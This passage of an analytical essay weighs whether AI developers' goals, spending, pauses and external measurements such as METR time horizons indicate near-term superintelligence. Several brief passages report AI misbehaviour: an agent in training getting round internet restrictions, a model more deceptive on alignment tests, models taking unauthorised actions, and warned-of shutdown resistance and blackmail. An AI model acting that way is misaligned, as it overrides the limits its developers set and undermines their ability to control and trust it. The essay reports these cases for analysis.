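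The long list of names is weaker evidence than it looks. Some signatories want AI to advance faster and others, such as Andrea Miotti, want to ban superintelligence, so they cannot all object to racing. They share the view that Anthropic does not deserve its reputation for safety. The newsletter does give a reason why this criticism might have been slow to appear. According to the Center, Anthropic's leaders built most of the organisations that work on AI safety and provide nearly all their funding, which makes people in the field reluctant to criticise the company.

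Amodei answers that Anthropic's strategy is to set an example of responsible behaviour and let competition spread it, not to rush to finish a safe system before rivals finish a dangerous one. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He has also begun calling for laws that would slow the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out in time if it can't be.

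People who have worked at Anthropic describe its motives differently. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that its leaders were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that AI developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

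Even if Amodei is right about his own intentions, his reply doesn't answer the objection, because rivals respond to a better model from Anthropic in the same way whether or not Anthropic was hurrying. He writes that the strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also concedes that a company in second place can lead by example, though with less influence. His argument is therefore a fairly good reason for Anthropic to stay close to the front, but a poor reason for it to be first.

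Another problem with believing that others will build it anyway is that every developer can believe this. OpenAI gave much the same reason in 2023. If five companies each go ahead because they believe they are more careful than the other four, at least four of them are wrong.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Google (2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set a higher standard in February 2026, when he told a panel that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis still named AGI as the goal later that year.

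In 2023, researchers at the company published a scale that rates AI systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how general they are. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives these levels of performance:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
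| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The researchers placed the chess program Stockfish at Level 5, but only as a narrow system. They called a general system at that level "Artificial Superintelligence", according to the copy of their table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). They rated the chatbots of 2023, such as ChatGPT, as "Emerging AGI", according to a summary by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

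So on this scale, a company that says it is working towards AGI could mean anything from a system as capable as a competent office worker to a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human. They think AI is unlikely to stop improving there, and discuss four ways it might reach superintelligence: more computing power, new methods, large groups of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, co-wrote the paper. It is research rather than a company plan, but it shows that people at the top of Google DeepMind are thinking seriously about what comes after AGI.

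The company's newer method for measuring progress focuses on the human level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten abilities, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculating the share of people each system beats at each ability. Good tests don't yet exist for several of the ten.

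This would be a sensible way to recognise AGI, but it would not tell us much about superintelligence. Suppose the sample has 1,000 people and a system reaches the 99th percentile on every ability. About ten people would still match or beat it at each one, and the sample might not include a single leading scientist. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability.

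### Hassabis's test

Hassabis has also proposed a much harder test. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call it AGI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) explains why this is so difficult. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. Choosing those assumptions was harder, because there was very little experimental data to suggest them. He argued in January 2026 that language models cannot make this jump at all. The test is slightly easier than that, because a system trained on the science of 1911 would already have special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.

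Elon Musk objected that the Einstein test describes superintelligence rather than AGI, because Einstein was so exceptional, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. His objection holds under Google's definition of AGI, since hardly anybody could derive general relativity. It fails under Hassabis's definition, which requires AGI to do whatever humans can, including what Einstein did.

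The test has two practical weaknesses. It covers only one achievement in one subject, so a system could pass and still be bad at law or managing people. A system could also fail because it had too little text to train on, since the writing that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what developers now use.

### Comparing the descriptions

The table puts these targets beside two from the companies that do use the word.

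| Target | Whom it has to match or beat | At what | Speed and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" | Humans, by a wide margin | Chosen fields, such as medicine | Not stated |
| Google's AGI | Humans in general | Most cognitive tasks | Not stated |
| Hassabis's AGI | Humans, including the most gifted | All human cognitive abilities | Not stated |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
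| OpenAI's superintelligence | The smartest humans with AI to help them | Not stated | Not stated |
| ASI, as Genewein and colleagues define it | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks | At least ten times faster than the experts |

The names developers give their goals don't reliably show which system would be more capable. Microsoft calls its target superintelligence, but Amodei's "powerful AI" would be able to do far more. Government rules for companies that say they are building superintelligence would therefore cover Microsoft's system for diagnosing patients but not what Amodei describes as a "country of geniuses".

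Anyone planning for these systems should therefore go by what the developer expects the system to do, whatever the developer calls it. The important details are whom the system can outperform and in how many fields, how long it can work without supervision, and how many copies its owner can run. By those standards, Anthropic's goal is similar to OpenAI's and Meta's. Google DeepMind's probably is too, since Hassabis's version of AGI would have to match the best human minds at everything, and a company that built such a system could run many copies of it.

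## What a stated goal tells an outside observer

When a company announces that it is trying to build superintelligence, that is good evidence that it is trying. It is much weaker evidence that the company will succeed soon. A formula keeps the two apart:

P(arrival) = P(serious attempt) × P(success if attempted and not stopped)

P stands for probability, and "arrival" means that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years. The formula gives the probability of arrival if nobody intervenes. An observer who thinks governments might stop the attempt should multiply the result by the probability that they won't.

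### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is seriously trying to build superintelligence, then reads its announcement that this is its goal. Suppose also that a company that is seriously trying is nine times as likely to make such an announcement as one that isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio. The odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a probability of 90%.

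Now take the other factor, whether a serious attempt would succeed within ten years, and start it at 20%. An oil company announces that it is drilling whether or not there is oil in the ground, and an AI company will likewise announce its goal whether or not it can reach it. Its researchers may know slightly more than outsiders do, so let the chance of an announcement be 0.9 if the goal is reachable and 0.8 if it isn't. The new probability is

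(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 22%

The announcement therefore raises the probability of arrival from 10% to about 20%, and nearly all of the increase comes from learning that the company is trying. An observer who already knows the company is trying will learn very little from the next announcement.

Costly signals can be stronger evidence than a stated goal. If an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is reachable, and a developer does something three times as likely if it is reachable than if it isn't, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. A second such signal would raise the chance to 69%, but only if the two were independent. If one company builds data centres because its rival did, the second set of data centres adds little evidence.

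A signal supports a claim only if it would be expensive to send when the claim is false. A data centre costs billions of dollars, but if superintelligence never arrives, its owner can still use it to run ordinary AI for paying customers.

Any signal is also limited because a company's actions reveal what its leaders believe, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the leaders would have a 60% chance of believing superintelligence is near if it is, and a 50% chance if it isn't. An observer who put the probability that it is near at 20% would then raise that estimate only to 23%, even after learning for certain that the leaders believe it.

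### The hype objection

The word "superintelligence" attracts investors, staff and press coverage, so a company has reasons to use it whatever it plans to do. The ratio of nine in the example should therefore be lower. If companies making a serious attempt are only twice as likely to use the word as other companies, the observer ends up 67% sure of a serious attempt instead of 90%, and the probability of arrival is about 15%. The other factor hardly changes, because the calculation already gives the announcement almost no weight there.

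The timing of some announcements supports the objection. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might be able to improve itself within two years and called on developers to slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale only days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* calls the company's prospectus the nearest thing the technology industry's investment wave has to a written creed.

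The usual reply to the claim that AI developers are interested only in money is that such companies would not frighten customers with warnings or hold back products they could sell. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose to keep testing it rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that Anthropic's decision likely cost it billions of dollars.

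But anyone who warns that a product might overwhelm humanity is also advertising it as extremely capable. The State of AI, a small news outlet, argues that talk of existential risk has done Anthropic little harm and has helped its brand. Even when Anthropic withheld Claude, it recovered some of what it lost, because the decision gave it a reputation for caution that helped it recruit.

Cynics can find another example in the stock market. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the Monday when Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise shows that a company can announce a delay without its share price falling, but it doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Amodei's essay also mentioned that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and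 shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported.

The reply is stronger against warnings than against delays, because issuing a warning requires little sacrifice. A company that cancels a finished product loses the sales, even if the publicity is good.

### Spending and contracts

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. On 10 November 2026 it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of the rest runs to 2045. The founders admitted in their letter to investors that such spending would look "irresponsibly large at first glance", as quoted in the radio interview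 *Anthropic is preparing to go public. A look at the company's plan* (Inskeep and Newton, 2026).

Some commentators think only superintelligence could justify sums like these. *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026), by the technology writer John Gruber, argues that the share sale makes sense only for someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to "a godlike super intelligence". *Anthropic’s S-1*, from the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth, also treats the commitments as a bet on superintelligence.

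Anthropic's sales suggest that it could meet its commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Four quarters like that would bring in $68 billion, nearly enough to pay the coming year's commitments, though not the company's other costs. Cabot Wealth puts the amount due by the end of 2030 at nearly $450 billion, an average of about $106 billion a year. To bring in that much, sales would have to rise by a little over half from their third-quarter level, and they rose by 47% between the second and third quarters.

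Anthropic's own argument to investors is also about demand. The company values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year, and $106 billion is less than 0.3% of that. Casey Newton explained in the interview that developers have to order computing power years ahead because data centres take so long to build. A company that expected AI to level off at the ability of a good accountant would still want most of these computers, so the commitments are strong evidence that Anthropic expects to sell much more AI, but only slight evidence about superintelligence.

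Demand could fall short of expectations. Cabot Wealth found the customer results in the filing impressive for software, cybersecurity and life sciences but poor elsewhere. Weak demand would be bad for Anthropic's shareholders, but it would also be little evidence of whether superintelligence is possible.

It would be more informative to know how much computing a developer uses for training and research rather than for serving customers. Current demand would not easily explain heavy use of computing for research that could not earn money for years.

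The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI is evidence of what the companies believe about AGI, rather than superintelligence. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on the answer. The clause suggests that both companies thought AGI was possible, and that Microsoft didn't want to leave the judgement to a partner that could gain from it. But the clause requires almost nothing of either company if AGI never arrives, and it doesn't show when either expected AGI.

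### Pauses and delays

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after the Hugging Face incident. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone now added about 20% to the computing it monitored.

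In September OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after an agent in training used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to question a public chatbot, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). The company planned to resume only after adding safeguards, according to Report's *OpenAI приостановила обучение наиболее эффективных ИИ-моделей* (2026), which cited Axios. Later that month it cancelled the imminent release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more deceptive.

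These decisions cost OpenAI money, which makes it hard to believe that its concern about safety is only talk. They are weaker evidence that it expects superintelligence, because it would have had good reason to stop even if it expected AI to improve very little. A model that deceives its users is a bad product, and a company whose agents have broken into another business has to worry about lawsuits. The incidents do show that present models are capable enough to cause trouble and that their developers can't fully control them.

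When OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Fortune reported that Anthropic had also paused some training after its own models took unauthorised actions (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan, 2026).

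Anthropic's later delay is more informative because no incident forced it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the delay was meant to hold Anthropic to a higher standard of safety, and that the company would wait longer if the safety work wasn't good enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

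The delay may hurt Anthropic less than it appears to. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic was also so short of computers in the third quarter that it rented $5.0 billion worth at short notice, at well above its usual prices, so it could presumably serve customers with any computers that pretraining leaves free. Its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they can accept a delay that other shareholders dislike. Most outsiders also have to take the company's word that it would otherwise have started in November.

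Anthropic is also testing a rule that, after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei describes this as a first step towards speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The rule would have little point unless Anthropic thought that AI might soon do most of its research, so it is some evidence that the company believes this. But the rule delays Anthropic only a little, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

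### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares can be sued over what its prospectus says, so a prospectus should be more reliable than an essay. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported. The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that it also warned of models that resist being shut down or resort to blackmail.

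These passages show that Anthropic considers an existential disaster possible, but not that it considers one likely. The State of AI argues that legal liability makes the warnings more serious than Anthropic's earlier statements. But while investors can sue over a danger the company left out, they have much less reason to sue because it listed one that never materialised. Lawyers therefore include remote possibilities, and nearly a third of this filing is about risk.

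The filing is more useful where it describes what the company does now. Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Investors would have grounds to complain if that were false.

Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, which would be odd if the warnings were there to impress investors. The Los Angeles Times is more suspicious of the company's noble language in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and quotes the company's admission that it can't promise to achieve its purpose.

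Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models entirely on its own without giving up safety, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

The most specific disclosure concerns a capability threshold in Anthropic's safety policy called "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 2 November the company told investors that it might meet this threshold "imminently". Eight days later it announced that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones. The claim suits Anthropic's pitch to investors, who like a product that improves itself. But it also brings extra safety duties and invites closer scrutiny from regulators, so Anthropic had reasons not to make it.

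This is the part of the filing that bears most directly on superintelligence, because it concerns recursive self-improvement. In the example's terms, it might deserve a ratio of two, and the pages on extinction a ratio barely above one.

### Promises that Anthropic weakened

Anthropic has also dropped promises when they became inconvenient. Its policy used to require it to pause or delay training a more advanced model if the model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company removed that requirement in February 2026.

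In an earlier, smaller case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define each level of risk in its policy before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections for level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not published the full definition of level 4 that it had promised. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was out of date and that its current policy specified which abilities would put a model at level 4. The current policy no longer included the detailed warning signs that the original promise covered.

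A company sacrifices nothing when it first makes a promise about dangerous future models. Keeping the promise requires sacrifices only once those models exist, so an observer should give little credit for the promise and wait to see whether the company keeps it. Anthropic has sometimes made such sacrifices. In February 2025, while closing an investment round, it held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for most of a week to check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Amodei called the decision painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's overall record as mixed, saying the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

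Anthropic is more likely to keep trying now that it has dropped the pause requirement, one of the few things that would have obliged it to stop. Without that requirement, the present delay until January is the company's choice, and none of its own rules prevents it from choosing differently next time.

### Forecasts and their record

How much weight the developers' beliefs deserve depends on how often they have been right. These are some of the dated forecasts they have made:

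- **July 2023:** Amodei told US senators that AI able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025.
- **2024:** Anthropic planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 that year. By the autumn Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.
- **By June 2025:** Amodei expected AI to transform society on a massive scale, possibly in 2026 and almost certainly before 2030.
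- **October 2025:** OpenAI set itself the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
- **June 2026:** Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought fully self-written code possible within two years, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*.
- **October 2026:** Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.
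- **November 2026:** Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

The Opus 3.5 forecast failed, though it should have been the easiest to get right because it concerned the company's own product and a date only months away. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its research intern goal on time. This is a real success, since many people would have found the forecast implausible a few years earlier, but OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had been met. OpenAI has also underestimated progress, predicting only very small AI discoveries for 2026.

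Several of the other forecasts are nearly impossible to score. A forecast that something could happen as soon as 2025 isn't strictly wrong if it doesn't happen that year. Amodei's early date for the transformation of society has almost passed, and most people still have their jobs, but his forecast can't be called clearly mistaken before 2030. Legg's forecast is easier to score because it gives both a probability and a date. Even so, one result won't show much about whose forecast was better. If Minimal AGI arrives in time, Legg will have given that outcome about twice the probability that a sceptic at 30% did, and if it doesn't, the sceptic will have the same advantage.

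Developers see some evidence before anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 survey of 130 of the company's research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would with no AI. According to PYMNTS, a University of Cambridge paper reported that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its models completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. People who watch that happen every day should be better than outsiders at predicting the next few months of research automation.

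AI developers aren't always quick to notice when their own progress speeds up, and Anthropic admitted to investors that it had sometimes failed to do so promptly. Its staff's estimates of their own output may also be wrong, which is one reason to prefer outside measurements of what the models can do.

We can infer even less from their record about superintelligence, because nearly all of these forecasts are about AGI, automated research or particular products. The predictions closest to superintelligence, Amodei's for powerful AI and Altman's "few thousand days", are not due yet.

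## Evidence that does not rest on the developers' word

Anyone can pay to test a public AI model, and a computer can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it. Such evidence helps in judging whether a serious attempt to build superintelligence would succeed, which the developers' announcements barely address. The evidence is much better for work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than for work that an expert must judge.

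### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is probably the best-known outside measure of AI progress. The length is how long a skilled person would need, so it measures difficulty and not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

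1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times. A program scores the results, and people review any run in which the agent may have cheated.
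3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon a lot. If *β* were 0.8, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of just under five hours at 80%.

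Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR needed harder tasks to measure the latest models. Its previous set of 228, introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, which made the estimates very uncertain. For one model, the estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

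### Extrapolating to a working year

If the trend continues, the number of months until models reach a given horizon is

3.6 × log₂(target in hours ÷ 27)

Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months from November 2026, to September 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, to the autumn of 2028. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, the dates would be the spring of 2028 and the summer of 2030.

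The dates depend far more on how fast the horizons double than on how long they are now. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human timings could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that large would move each date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, but this possible bias remains untested.

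A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this easier range doesn't explain the recent pace.

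The pace could still change. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth of about ten times a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A large budget is harder to multiply by ten than a small one. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still growth of about ten times a year. AI could also speed up AI research, which would make the dates come sooner.

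We may never find out whether the trend reaches 2,000 hours, because timing a few people on a year-long task takes a year, and on the current trend the models' horizon would grow tenfold in that time.

### Why a long horizon is not superintelligence

A model's failures aren't random, so repeated attempts help less than its average success rate suggests. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third of them and always failed another third. Repeated attempts therefore could not raise its success rate on those tasks much beyond two-thirds. If failures were random, a model that failed half the time would have a 97% chance of success when run five times, keeping any correct answer.

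The human standard is also too low for judging superintelligence. Because METR's testers don't know the project, METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would complete half of the year-long software projects that a capable newcomer could complete. This would be extremely valuable, but superintelligence has to outperform the best people, and at far more than software. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

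Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks involve no other agents, mistakes in them rarely have consequences, and Witkin calls the sample of human testers small and biased. These are good reasons to distrust the number of hours, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend, since a test that is unrealistic in the same way every year can still show improvement. AI could be improving more slowly at real work, though, and the test would not show it.

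METR has begun using tasks that people have to judge. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on tasks of this kind too. METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

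### The doubled pace at Anthropic

Public tests don't cover the models that companies use internally before releasing them. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, finding out how much AI was speeding up research there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted free use of the models but no payment.

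METR's access included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews, according to METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

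That estimate depends on some debatable choices. Bot Mutiny notes that other ways of doing the analysis give from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

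Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is compatible with research going only twice as fast. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes

0.45 + (0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.50

of the original time. In this example, even infinitely fast AI would make research only 2.2 times as fast until it took over some of the other 45%. METR found no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it saw more data.

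METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that does not rely on what staff say about themselves. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covered only one task, and it measured the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the total speedup from AI.

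METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check.

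Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of this. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic, about when the company's models crossed its threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already done so in July, months before Anthropic announced it.

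### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest examples of AI doing intellectual work that the best human experts had failed to do. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, so nobody has to trust the company whose model found the proof.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained that OpenAI had not properly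 credited the human work behind the proof.

On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar is true in infinite dimensions, specifically whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator with no such subspace, and a formal version of the argument passed computer checks, according to the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*.

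It's fair to call these results superhuman, since generations of specialists had failed to get them. They also show that a system trained on human writing can go beyond what people already know. But failed attempts do unusually little harm in mathematics, because a checker can reject a thousand wrong proofs and keep the one that is right. An AI system that negotiates treaties or runs a hospital has no such checker, and its mistakes have consequences. People had also chosen and precisely stated both problems long before any AI worked on them.

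The same difference may affect broader measures of progress. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, but warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Developers can easily use reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can recognise the right answer.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Its staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled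 for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

Astra and Fable roughly tie on Epoch's index of test scores, but they were 17 points apart on this test of real work. Anthropic's claim that the pace of improvement has doubled is based partly on a version of the same index, so it may overstate how much faster the models are improving at real work. Epoch tested only its own kind of work, and a research group's standards for its staff are probably high, but a superintelligent system should still have passed easily.

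The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents, given projects that freelancers had completed for real clients, produce work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about double its figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

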